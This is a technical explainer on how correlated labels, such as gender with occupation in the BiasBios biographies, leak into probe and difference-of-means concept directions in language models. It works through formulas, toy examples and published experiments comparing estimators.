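# How spurious correlations contaminate probe and difference-of-means concept directions

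## How concept directions are estimated from labelled data

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that represents one concept, such as a statement's truth, a review's sentiment or a person's occupation. Researchers estimate it from two sets of labelled examples, one with the concept and one without, then use it to detect the concept in new inputs, steer the network towards the concept, or remove it. The vector can also include any other difference between the two sets. For example, a vector estimated from biographies of surgeons and nurses can encode gender as well as occupation, because most of the surgeons are men and most of the nurses are women.

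The biographies come from BiasBios, a dataset that De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, and kept 397,340 biographies across twenty-eight occupations. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, a binary simplification that they acknowledge. *Balancing the Scales* (2024), a paper on fair classification, lists 11,301 male and 1,972 female surgeons, and 1,735 male and 17,236 female nurses, so 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. A direction that separates the two occupations will also separate men from women most of the time, so a "surgeon" direction fitted to these texts may partly be a "male" direction.

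The original paper contains a hint of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained a classifier on the words of the biographies rather than on a network's activations. It labelled 71% of the male surgeons correctly but only 54.5% of the female surgeons.

### Activations, probes and class means

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined a model whose activations have 2,304 entries. Most work on concept directions uses the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

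To get one vector per text, the researcher must choose a layer and a position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the activation at the punctuation mark that ends a statement. They had found that swapping activations around that position changed whether the model answered true or false. Others use the last token of the prompt or average over all tokens. The choice can determine the result. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a direction for detecting whether a prompt looks like a test performed near chance in most layers of one model, Nemotron3-49B, when the researchers read it at the last token. For that model, they also reported results from an average over tokens.

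Call the chosen vector h. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts the label from h while the model itself stays frozen. The usual choice is logistic regression:

p(T = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here T is the label, for instance 1 for surgeon and 0 for nurse. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that make the observed labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The vector w is the concept direction, and w·h + b is the input's score.

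The difference of means needs no training at all. The researcher averages the activations of the examples with the concept, averages those without it, and subtracts:

d = μ₊ − μ₋

The score is d·h, the dot product of the direction d and the activation h, and a common cut-off is the midpoint between the two classes' average scores. The labelled sample can be very small. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) computed both probe and difference-of-means directions for French against English from 30 pairs of sentences.

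Logistic regression and the difference of means can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case in which the model's directions for truth and some other feature are not at right angles. Logistic regression then tilts its vector to reduce interference from the other feature, which improves classification but moves the vector off the truth direction. The difference of means still points along the truth direction in this case. But their argument assumes that the other feature varies independently of truth in the dataset, and in BiasBios gender does not vary independently of occupation. Most of the surgeons are men and most of the nurses are women, so subtracting one occupation's average from the other's leaves some of the difference between men and women in d (the next section derives how much).

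Equal class sizes do not remove spurious correlations. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* used exactly 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept to rule out class imbalance, but in a sample of 5,000 surgeons and 5,000 nurses from BiasBios, the surgeons would still be mostly men and the nurses mostly women.

### Detecting, steering and removing

A concept direction v, scaled to length one, can be used for detection, steering or concept removal. Detection compares the score v·h with a threshold, where h is the model's activation. Steering replaces h with h + c·v, where c is the strength, and the model continues from there. Concept removal replaces h with h − (v·h)v, which has no component along v. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* built its direction from sixteen pairs of prompts and used it for both detection and steering. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used removal, generalised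 from one direction to a small subspace, to test whether a model could still distinguish "does A cause B" from "does B cause A" internally.

If the surgeon direction contains some "male", the effect depends on how the direction is used. A detector gives male nurses scores that are too high, and steering towards "surgeon" also moves the activation towards "male". Removing the direction takes out part of what the model encodes about gender along with the occupation. The reverse can also happen. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) consider a gender probe that has picked up some information about profession, so using it to remove gender from a profession classifier also removes some of that information.

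The same vector also may not work for both reading and steering. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a separate vector for each purpose and prove that the two match only under a particular choice of inner product, the rule for measuring angles in the space.

### Target, nuisance and leakage

The target, T, is the attribute a direction should capture. A nuisance, N, is another attribute that co-occurs with the target in the labelled data. For the surgeon direction, T is occupation and N is gender, with N = 1 for male.

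The agreement rate, ρ, is the share of examples in which the two labels match. It is 1 when the labels always match and, if the classes are equal in size, 0.5 when they are uncorrelated. In BiasBios, where a match is a male surgeon or a female nurse, 28,537 of the 32,244 surgeons and nurses match, so ρ is about 0.88. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports that words such as "not" and "never" appear in 64% of negative Amazon reviews and 30% of positive ones, which gives an agreement rate of about 0.67 between negation and negative sentiment. First-person words appear in 66% and 68%, an agreement rate of about 0.49, so they carry almost no information about sentiment.

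A correlation like the one in BiasBios is spurious in the sense that the two attributes can vary separately but rarely do in the sample. Female surgeons and male nurses exist. Park and colleagues formalize the idea that attributes can vary separately by calling two concepts causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word that has become French cannot also become Russian. Park and colleagues note that if French text were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could also pick up "male".

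In *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability*, Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis (2023) made gender and occupation perfectly correlated in training by keeping only male surgeons and female nurses from a medical subset of BiasBios. They fine-tuned whole classifiers rather than fitting probes to frozen activations. Almost all of the classifiers scored zero on male nurses, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The exception was a method that replaced names, pronouns and titles with neutral ones before training. The texts contained the information needed to tell the occupations apart, but gender predicted the training labels at least as well.

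Text probability can be a nuisance variable, just as a social attribute can. In Marks and Tegmark's statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model assigns to the text. When the statements include "not", the correlation is −0.63, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false even though the model assigns "France" a high probability. A truth direction estimated only from the statements without "not" could therefore largely be a direction for probable text.

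Leakage is the part of a direction, or of its score, that responds to the nuisance while the target is held fixed. For example, if the target is profession and the nuisance is gender, a simple check is to test whether the score ranks male surgeons above female surgeons, then repeat the test for nurses. Klein quantifies leakage by averaging how far the ranking is from chance in the two groups.

Men and women in the same occupation may write different biographies, so this number needs careful interpretation. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles, balanced the sample by occupation and gender, and could still predict gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy. They suggest that men and women may have different specialisms within an occupation. A score that ranks male surgeons higher might therefore respond to specialism rather than gender. A better test is to change only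 the gender in a biography and check whether the score changes. Klein also did this on BiasBios, and a later section reports the results.

### Why accuracy does not reveal leakage

The usual evidence for a concept direction is decodability, or how well its score predicts labels on held-out examples. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

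Klein gives an example in which this measure cannot distinguish a clean score from a contaminated one. The clean score is the target itself, s₁ = T, and the contaminated score adds half the nuisance, s₂ = T + 0.5N.

| Biography | T | N | s₁ = T | s₂ = T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Female surgeon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Male nurse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Female nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

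The lowest-scoring surgeon gets 1 under s₂, and the highest-scoring nurse gets 0.5. Every surgeon therefore ranks above every nurse under both scores, and both have an AUROC of 1. But changing only the gender in a biography leaves s₁ unchanged and moves s₂ by half the distance between a surgeon and a nurse of the same gender. A larger test set would not reveal this sensitivity to gender, because the ranking contains no errors.

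Much worse scores also do well when the training and test examples have the same correlation, as they do if both come from one collection. The score s = T + 1.5N ranks every male nurse above every female surgeon, but it still has an AUROC of 0.986 because, at BiasBios rates, only about 1.4% of surgeon–nurse pairs consist of a female surgeon and a male nurse. Even s = N, which contains no information about occupation beyond gender, has an AUROC of 0.88.

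The standard controls for probes mostly test for faults other than spurious correlations. One control is to shuffle the training labels and check that accuracy falls to chance. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used it to test whether a probe's performance depended on the match between activations and labels. But shuffling the occupation labels also breaks their link with gender, so a probe that reads only gender would also fall to chance and pass the test. A more relevant precaution in the same paper was to leave entire types of scenario out of training so that the probe could not rely on recurring settings.

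*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used probes on activations to predict how a model would resolve a conflict between instructions. The difference of means reached a balanced accuracy of 0.81 and logistic regression 0.92, while shuffled labels gave about 0.50. A classifier given only a description of the prompt (the type of constraint, the styles involved, the direction of the conflict) instead of activations reached 0.80. The 0.81 is therefore very weak evidence that the difference of means captured anything more than the type of constraint, though the similar scores do not prove that it relied on constraint type.

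### What the probe learned, what the model represents, what the model uses

Suppose the surgeon direction does respond to gender. There are several possible reasons, and people often run them together.

A direction estimated for an occupation may respond to gender because of the labelled data. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, expresses a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the model's original training data and the labelled examples used for probing. Changing the labelled examples alone can change the direction. If the response to gender disappears when a researcher uses a sample with as many women as men in each occupation, the response came from the original sample and is weak evidence about the model.

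A language model's own directions for "surgeon" and "male" could also point partly the same way. This overlap would exist whatever the labelled data look like, so balancing the sample would not remove it. High probe accuracy does not establish what the model represents either. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) imagine a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Most words belong almost always to one category, so the probe may simply identify the word and infer the category from it. They instead reverse the regression, predicting the activations from word identity and grammatical category together, then dropping one of them and measuring how much worse the prediction gets. If dropping the category makes no difference, the activations held no information about it beyond the identity of the word. They acknowledge that this method is still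 observational and cannot show what the model does with the information.

Testing whether a model uses a concept direction requires intervening on its activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for a published truth probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's True/False answer depended on them. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

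The gap shrinks in their robustness checks, to 10.5% against 5.9% across five resamples and 12.2% against 8.5% on held-out statements, and it concerns one probe on one model. It also doesn't show that the probe was contaminated, because a feature can represent truth without affecting the model's answer. Conversely, a contaminated direction can affect the output. A model may well use gender when it writes about surgeons, and a direction that contains gender would then affect what it writes but measure occupation poorly. Klein therefore limits the claims of *Decodability Is Not Validity* to what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it.

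## Why correlated labels tilt the estimated direction

A simple model is enough to calculate how much of a nuisance ends up in a concept direction. Write an activation x as a sum of three parts:

x = T·u + N·v + ε

As before, T is 1 for surgeons and N is 1 for men. The noise ε is random with mean zero and independent of both labels. The vectors u and v are the network's own directions for occupation and gender. For now, they have length one and are at right angles, so any gender component in the estimated direction must come from the data rather than the network. Each label is 1 for half of the examples, and the two labels match at the agreement rate ρ. Klein simulates activations with this model, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) starts from nearly the same equation, which adds an intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise.

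### The difference of means

Every surgeon has T = 1, so u appears in full in the surgeons' average. A share ρ of the surgeons are men, so v appears with weight ρ. The nurses have T = 0, and a share 1 − ρ of them are men. The noise averages out, which leaves

μ₊ = u + ρv

μ₋ = (1 − ρ)v

d = μ₊ − μ₋ = u + (2ρ − 1)v

At ρ = 0.5 the gender term is zero. At ρ = 0.9 the direction is u + 0.8v, so changing only a person's gender moves the score d·x by 0.8, while changing only the occupation moves it by 1. Collecting more biographies with the same correlation does not remove the gender term, because 0.8v is part of the true difference between the two population means and a larger sample only makes the estimate more precise.

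The coefficient on v is the share of men among surgeons minus the share among nurses, even if the classes differ in size. In BiasBios those shares are 85.1% and 9.1%, so the coefficient would be 0.76. If real activations followed the model, a "surgeon" direction from BiasBios would contain about three quarters of the difference between men and women.

The results of Klein's simulation are close to the formula's predictions. The simulation used activations with 256 entries and noise that varied in size by direction, and it changed the nuisance exactly, by adding or subtracting v. When u and v were at right angles, this change shifted the score by about 0 at ρ = 0.5 and by about 0.75 of the gap between the target classes at ρ = 0.9. Logistic regression and partial least squares, a regression method that builds its prediction from a few directions, gave the same result.

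The tilted direction d can score higher than the clean direction u on held-out data. Suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction and ρ = 0.9. If the test set has the same correlation as the training set, u has an AUROC of 0.76 and d has 0.81. The gender component of d helps because gender predicts occupation in this sample. If the test set contains only female surgeons and male nurses, u still has 0.76 but d falls to 0.54, which is close to guessing.

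### The linear discriminant

A classifier weighs the evidence differently. The linear discriminant, one of the oldest linear classifiers, has a formula for its weights:

w = Σ⁻¹d

Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, which measures how much examples of the same occupation differ from each other. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which these examples vary a lot. Logistic regression has no such formula, but it similarly gives less weight to these directions.

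Say the noise has variance σ² in every direction. Among surgeons, activations vary along u only because of the noise, so the variance there is σ². Along v they also vary because some surgeons are men and some are women, which adds ρ(1 − ρ). Dividing each part of d by its variance, and then rescaling so that u has a coefficient of 1, gives

w ∝ u + [(2ρ − 1)σ² / (σ² + ρ(1 − ρ))] v

The table gives the coefficient on v, which is the leakage relative to the target.

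| Agreement rate ρ | Difference of means | Discriminant, σ² = 1 | Discriminant, σ² = 0.09 | Discriminant, σ² = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The discriminant picks up less gender than the difference of means because it accounts for the female surgeons and male nurses. They make gender vary within each occupation, and the discriminant gives gender less weight because of that variation. The difference of means only compares averages, so the spread around them doesn't affect it.

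The advantage fades as the noise grows. With σ² = 0.01, an activation at the surgeons' position along u makes "surgeon" about e⁵⁰ times as likely as "nurse". At ρ = 0.9, knowing for certain that the person is a man makes "surgeon" only nine times as likely, so gender adds almost nothing. With σ² = 1, the surgeons' position along u makes "surgeon" 1.6 times as likely, and the men's position along v makes it 1.5 times as likely. Position along v is then nearly as informative as position along u, so a classifier that predicts labels well has to use both.

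The middle noise level, σ² = 0.09, is the most worrying in practice. The clean direction u has an AUROC of 0.99, so most researchers would consider the concept cleanly decodable, yet the discriminant still has a leakage of 0.40 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1, the data contain no female surgeons or male nurses, so neither estimator can distinguish u from u + v.

These figures assume that the classifier can freely use within-class variation. Penalties on large weights limit this. Ridge regression predicts the label by least squares and penalises the squared length of w. The penalty affects the direction exactly as extra noise would, replacing σ² with σ² + λ, where λ is the penalty strength. With σ² = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, setting λ = 0.08 raises the leakage from 0.08 to 0.40. A very strong penalty gives the difference-of-means direction.

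Stopping training early has a similar effect. Logistic regression started from zero weights predicts 0.5 for every example, so with balanced classes its first gradient descent step points exactly along μ₊ − μ₋. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, make the same observation about classifiers trained to find steering vectors, and add that later steps can move far from this direction, especially with few examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* connects the classifier to the difference of means through continuum regression, a family of methods with one adjustable parameter. So two papers that report "a linear probe" may have directions with quite different leakage, depending on the penalty and the length of training.

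### Leakage when the target alone is enough

In the formula above, the discriminant's leakage goes to zero as the noise does. But Kumar and colleagues prove that a max-margin classifier can still use gender even when occupation is perfectly readable.

A max-margin classifier separates two classes with the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example. That distance is called the margin. Support vector machines work this way, and Kumar and colleagues note that logistic regression on separable data also converges to the max-margin direction under mild conditions if training continues indefinitely. Perfectly separable data are common in this field because a separating boundary almost always exists when each activation vector has more entries than there are examples, whatever the labels are.

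Their Lemma 3.1 makes these assumptions:

- The activation splits into two blocks of coordinates, one that responds to the target and one that responds to the nuisance. The network is frozen and the activations are centred on zero.
- The target's block alone separates the two classes perfectly.
- Take the best max-margin probe that uses only the target's block, and find the examples that lie closest to its boundary. For those examples, the nuisance's block also separates the classes.

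Under these assumptions, the max-margin probe gives the nuisance a non-zero weight, even though using it does not improve accuracy. The nuisance needs to predict the label only for the examples nearest the boundary. In the paper's own illustration, a probe for gender tilts towards profession, the reverse of the surgeon example. A later section covers using such a probe to remove gender.

The proof starts from the clean probe and rotates its weight vector slightly towards the nuisance, keeping its length fixed. Rotating by a small angle θ multiplies the target's contribution by cos θ, a fractional loss of about θ²/2. The nuisance's contribution grows in proportion to sin θ, which is about θ. For a small enough angle, the gain is larger than the loss, so every example nearest the boundary moves further away from it. Examples that started further away can move slightly closer without reducing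 the margin. The rotated probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one.

An example with four points shows this. Let the first coordinate be the target and the second the nuisance. The positive examples are at (1, 1) and (2, −1), and the negatives are their reflections through the origin, at (−1, −1) and (−2, 1).

| Weights | Distance of (1, 1) from the boundary | Distance of (2, −1) from the boundary | Margin |
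|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), target only | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (2/3, 1/3), the optimum | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The clean probe makes no errors, but the probe with the largest margin gives the nuisance half as much weight as the target. Its boundary is farther from (1, 1) than the clean one and closer to (2, −1), which was farther away than it needed to be. As a result, a new positive example at (0.4, −1), which the clean probe classifies correctly, falls on the wrong side of the max-margin boundary.

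If the minority example, the positive whose nuisance value does not match, moves from (2, −1) to (a, −1), and its mirror image moves with it, the nuisance's weight relative to the target's is (a − 1)/2 for a between 1 and 3, and stays at 1 beyond 3. At a = 1 it is zero, because the positives (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally close to the boundary and no weight on the nuisance can move both of them further away. When a is below 1, the minority example is closer than the majority example and the probe tilts the other way. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient when the target's block is a single coordinate.

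In this example, the tilt of the max-margin direction doesn't depend on how many examples there are of each kind. The four points contain one example of each combination, so ρ is 0.5 and the difference of means is (3, 0), with no leakage. With nine copies of (1, 1) for every copy of (2, −1), and the same ratio among the negatives, the difference of means becomes (2.2, 1.6) and its leakage rises to 0.73. The max-margin direction stays the same because it depends on where the nearest examples lie.

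In real data, an unequal sample tends to create the geometry that the lemma requires. If a sample has 900 male surgeons and 100 female surgeons with the same amount of noise, the closest of the 900 will usually lie nearer to the boundary than the closest of the 100, because 900 draws produce more extreme values. But the lemma only guarantees that the nuisance's weight is not zero, so the size of that weight in a real model has to be measured experimentally.

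### Patterns and filters

On the argument so far, a classifier looks like the safer choice, at least when the target is easy to decode. A body of work that began in neuroimaging recommends the opposite. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between models that recover a signal from measurements and models that describe how the signal appears in the measurements. A classifier's weights are a filter, which is the best way to read the signal, while the difference of means is a pattern, which is the change in the measurements when the signal changes.

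In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) applied the distinction to concept activation vectors, as concept directions are often called in work on image networks. They object to classifiers because the weights respond to more than the concept. In particular, the weights tilt to cancel noise, even noise unrelated to the label.

Suppose a concept moves the activation by 1 along the first axis and has no effect on the second. Every activation also has noise with variance 1 along the diagonal, which changes both coordinates together, and a little noise with variance 0.1 in every direction. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but a classifier can use it to estimate the diagonal noise in the first coordinate and subtract it. The best weights are (1, −0.83), which are 40 degrees away from the concept's direction and raise the AUROC from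 0.82 to 0.95. The difference of means stays at (1, 0), which correctly describes how the concept changes the activation but is worse for detecting it.

Pahde and colleagues prove this for the general case, with noise at any angle, and show that both logistic regression and support vector machines learn the tilted weights. They also show that classifiers depend on the scale of the coordinates. Multiplying one coordinate by 1,000 multiplies the concept's change along it by 1,000, but divides its weight in unpenalised logistic regression by 1,000. Normalising the coordinates fixes this, but Pahde and colleagues note that people often skip that step.

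They then compared the two kinds of vector in image networks, where they could construct the true direction. They added a timestamp to 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, brightened a fifth of the hand X-rays in one age group, and used synthetic pictures of birds built from interchangeable parts. For each dataset, they made pairs of images with and without the concept and took the difference in activations as the true direction. In all thirteen convolutional layers of VGG16, the pattern had a higher cosine with the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine did, although the support vector machine separated the images better.

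The pattern also worked better than the support vector machine for repairing that network. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned the network to stop responding to the timestamp by penalizing its sensitivity along the estimated direction. The share of the network's decision traceable to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern and to 0.55 with the support vector machine. On two other networks the improvement was slight, from 0.30 to 0.28 and from 0.55 to 0.52.

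Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that classifier weights may be the better choice for deciding whether a concept is present in a sample. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the positive and negative activations overlap considerably along the difference of means, yet a linear classifier separates them relatively well, which is the pattern shared noise would produce.

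For steering, the difference of means is the better choice in theory. Im and Li consider pairs of activations, one with the desired behaviour and one without. The mean of the differences is the single vector that moves the negatives closest to their positives, measured by average squared distance. They tested several methods on Llama-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing a request or seeking wealth. The mean of differences gave higher accuracy than the classifier's direction on all seven, including 90% against 80% for refusal and 80% against 36% for self-awareness.

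Correlated labels still contaminate the difference of means. Pahde and colleagues prove that it is robust to noise, but they assume the noise is independent of the label, and gender in BiasBios is not. Their pattern is the covariance between activation and label divided by the variance of the label. In the additive model, the covariance between N and T divided by the variance of T is exactly 2ρ − 1, so the pattern includes N's direction with the same coefficient of 0.8 as before. They list disentangling correlated concepts as future research.

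Im and Li's result has the same limitation. The best vector for moving the average nurse onto the average surgeon includes a move from female towards male, because the nurses in the sample are more often female than the surgeons. Im and Li acknowledge that the optimal vector depends on the dataset.

The usual way to turn a filter into a pattern can even put leakage back. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses the conversion that Haufe and colleagues proposed, which multiplies the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of all the inputs:

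a = Σₓw

In neuroimaging this makes the weights easier to interpret, since the raw weights can reflect correlations among the inputs rather than the sources of activity. But in the additive model it turns the discriminant back into the difference of means. At ρ = 0.9 and σ² = 0.01, this raises the leakage from 0.08 to 0.8.

The choice therefore depends on the use and the data. If no relevant nuisance is correlated with the target in the sample, the difference of means is better for steering and for describing how a concept changes the activation, and a classifier is better for detection. If a nuisance is correlated, a classifier is less contaminated when the target is easy to decode, the penalty is light and the sample has enough counterexamples. With heavy noise or few counterexamples, the two are about equally contaminated. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*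 reports that results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is correlated with the type of bird, improve steadily as the direction moves from the classifier towards the pattern. Its aim there is to specify a concept rather than detect one. In the additive model, neither estimator recovers u from correlated data, but a conditional estimate does, as a later section explains.

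### Overlap

So far we have assumed that u and v do not overlap. Let g be the cosine of the angle between them, so g = 0 when they do not overlap and g = 1 when they are the same direction.

Take a balanced sample, with ρ = 0.5. The difference of means is then exactly u, which is the network's true direction for occupation. But the score is

u·x = T + gN + u·ε

and changing only the gender moves it by g. With g = 0.5, a male nurse scores half-way between a female nurse and a female surgeon, on average. The estimate has no error in it, and the reading still responds to gender.

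With both problems present, the shift from changing gender, as a share of the shift from changing occupation, is

(g + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)g)

At g = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9 this comes to 0.93, so gender affects the score almost as much as occupation does. Balancing the sample lowers it to 0.5, the part due to overlap.

Overlap is also hard to detect from AUROC, the usual measure of success. In Klein's simulation with uncorrelated training labels, increasing the overlap raised sensitivity to the nuisance by 0.83 to 0.87 for the difference of means, logistic regression and partial least squares, but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03. Klein offers the simulation as an illustration, not as a model of real representations. A later section reports how much overlap Klein measured in language models.

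A classifier can correct for overlap if the noise is small. Marks and Tegmark describe this case, in which logistic regression tilts away from a feature that varies independently of the target. On balanced data with g = 0.5, changing gender moves the linear discriminant's score by 0.42 of the occupation gap when σ² = 1, 0.16 when σ² = 0.09, and 0.03 when σ² = 0.01. Logistic regression did no better on Klein's simulated activations because they were noisy.

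The same correction makes the vector worse for steering. At σ² = 0.01, the discriminant's direction is proportional to u − 0.48v. Its score barely changes with gender because the subtracted part cancels the overlap. But adding this vector to an activation moves the activation towards "surgeon" and, by about half as much, away from "male".

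## Experiments that vary the correlation in the training data

According to the formulas in the previous section, a direction picks up more of the nuisance as the agreement rate rises. Researchers can test this by freezing a network, training the same kind of probe on samples with different agreement rates, and comparing the probes. The network stays the same, so if the probe changes with the agreement rate, the correlation caused the change.

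### A probe for an absent concept

Kumar and colleagues ran this test with negation as the target concept and contradiction as the nuisance. They used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence sometimes contradicts the first. Contradictions tend to contain negation words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing". To try to keep negation out of the network, the researchers fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, to detect contradictions using only examples without these words, so representing negation would not help with the task. They then froze the model and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether the second sentence contained a negation word.

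At an agreement rate of 0.5, the probe was right about half the time, as expected if the activations contain no information about negation. Its accuracy rose with the agreement rate. A researcher with only a correlated sample would have concluded that the model represented negation. The probe's results followed the same pattern with artificial sentences made of either number words or ordinary words, where the absent concept was sentence length.

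If the activations encode contradiction perfectly but don't encode negation at all, a negation probe can do no better than copy the contradiction label. At ρ = 0.9, copying gives 90% accuracy on negation. Kumar and colleagues found accuracies proportional to the agreement rate when they probed these models as the first step of concept removal. The baseline for a probe on correlated data is therefore closer to ρ than to 50%, although an accuracy of ρ does not prove that the concept is absent.

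They also checked where the probe made its errors. They took the examples whose two labels disagree, such as a contradiction with no negation word, and compared the probe's accuracy on them with that of a clean probe, trained on examples that all had the same contradiction label:

spuriousness = |1 − (probe's accuracy) / (clean probe's accuracy)|

This measure is 0 if the two probes do equally well and 1 if the contaminated probe gets every such example wrong. It increased with the agreement rate, as one would expect if the extra accuracy came from contradiction.

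In another run, the concept was present, and the probe scored about 94.5% on uncorrelated data. Its accuracy and spuriousness score both still rose with the agreement rate. The probe therefore became more contaminated even though the target was easy to decode, as Lemma 3.1 allows. The higher accuracy would also have looked like better evidence for the concept.

The 50% accuracy is the only evidence that negation was absent from the first model. RoBERTa had seen negation words in its original training, and a stronger probe might have found traces of them. But the comparison across agreement rates doesn't require negation to be completely absent, because whatever the model encoded about it was the same at every rate. Klein also trained at three agreement rates and measured leakage more directly, as the next section describes.

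### The size of the nuisance

Two nuisances with the same agreement rate can contaminate a probe by very different amounts. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters et al., 2026) simulated activations in which one coordinate encoded the target almost without noise, a second encoded the nuisance at five times the scale, and the rest were noise. The nuisance's agreement rate with the target was 0.9 in the 1,000 training examples and 0.5 in the test examples.

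The target alone was enough to classify nearly every example, but logistic regression relied heavily on the nuisance, and its test accuracy fell as the number of noise coordinates grew. With enough of them, the probe could use the nuisance for the 90% of examples where the target and nuisance labels match, and fit the other 10% using noise that happened to match their labels. Whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in every direction, reduced the problem.

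In the additive model, if the gender vector is k times as long as the occupation vector, the difference of means contains k times as much gender as it would if the two were equally long. Changing a person's gender also moves the activation k times as far, so the effect on the score is k² times as large. An agreement rate that does little harm when the nuisance feature's vector is short can therefore badly distort the scores when it is long. With k = 5 and ρ = 0.9, changing the gender would move the score 0.8 × 25 = 20 times as much as changing the occupation.

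### Four concepts in generated sentences

The most detailed experiment of this kind on language models is by Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences together with labels for four concepts:

- voice, which is active or passive
- tense, which is present or past
- sentiment, which is positive, neutral or negative
- domain, which is news, science, fantasy or other

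The sentence "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is active, in the present tense, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences. The main experiment oversampled positive science sentences to make science and positive sentiment co-occur. It then compared several ways of finding the concepts in the activations of two frozen models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

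They measured the association between labels with the correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated labels and 1 for labels that always match. For two balanced binary labels this equals 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the agreement rate, so coefficients of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to agreement rates of 0.75 and 0.95. The conversion is only approximate here because science and positive sentiment are each rarer than their alternatives. For each probe they equalised the number of positive and negative examples, which leaves the correlation in place.

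Their main measure is the mean correlation coefficient. For each concept value, such as "positive", they find the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with the label in the training data. They then measure that feature's correlation with the same label on 1,007 test sentences in which the concepts are uncorrelated, and average over values and concepts. For a probe, the feature is its score. If a "positive" score partly tracks science, its correlation with sentiment falls on the test set, because science doesn't predict sentiment there.

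The probes' scores held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the concepts and then got worse. When Mueller and colleagues repeated the experiment with past tense and passive voice, the probes again did well at lower correlations, but their scores dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

The linear discriminant from the previous section would do roughly this. On uncorrelated test data, leakage of c multiplies a score's correlation with the target by 1/√(1 + c²). The table applies this to balanced binary labels with noise σ² = 0.09.

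| Correlation between labels | Discriminant: leakage | Discriminant: share of clean correlation | Difference of means: leakage | Difference of means: share of clean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

At 0.5, the discriminant already has a leakage of 0.16, but this lowers the measure by only about 1%. Because the measure hardly responds to small leakage, a flat curve doesn't show that the probes were free of leakage. The probes were all logistic regressions, and a difference-of-means direction would probably have got worse much sooner.

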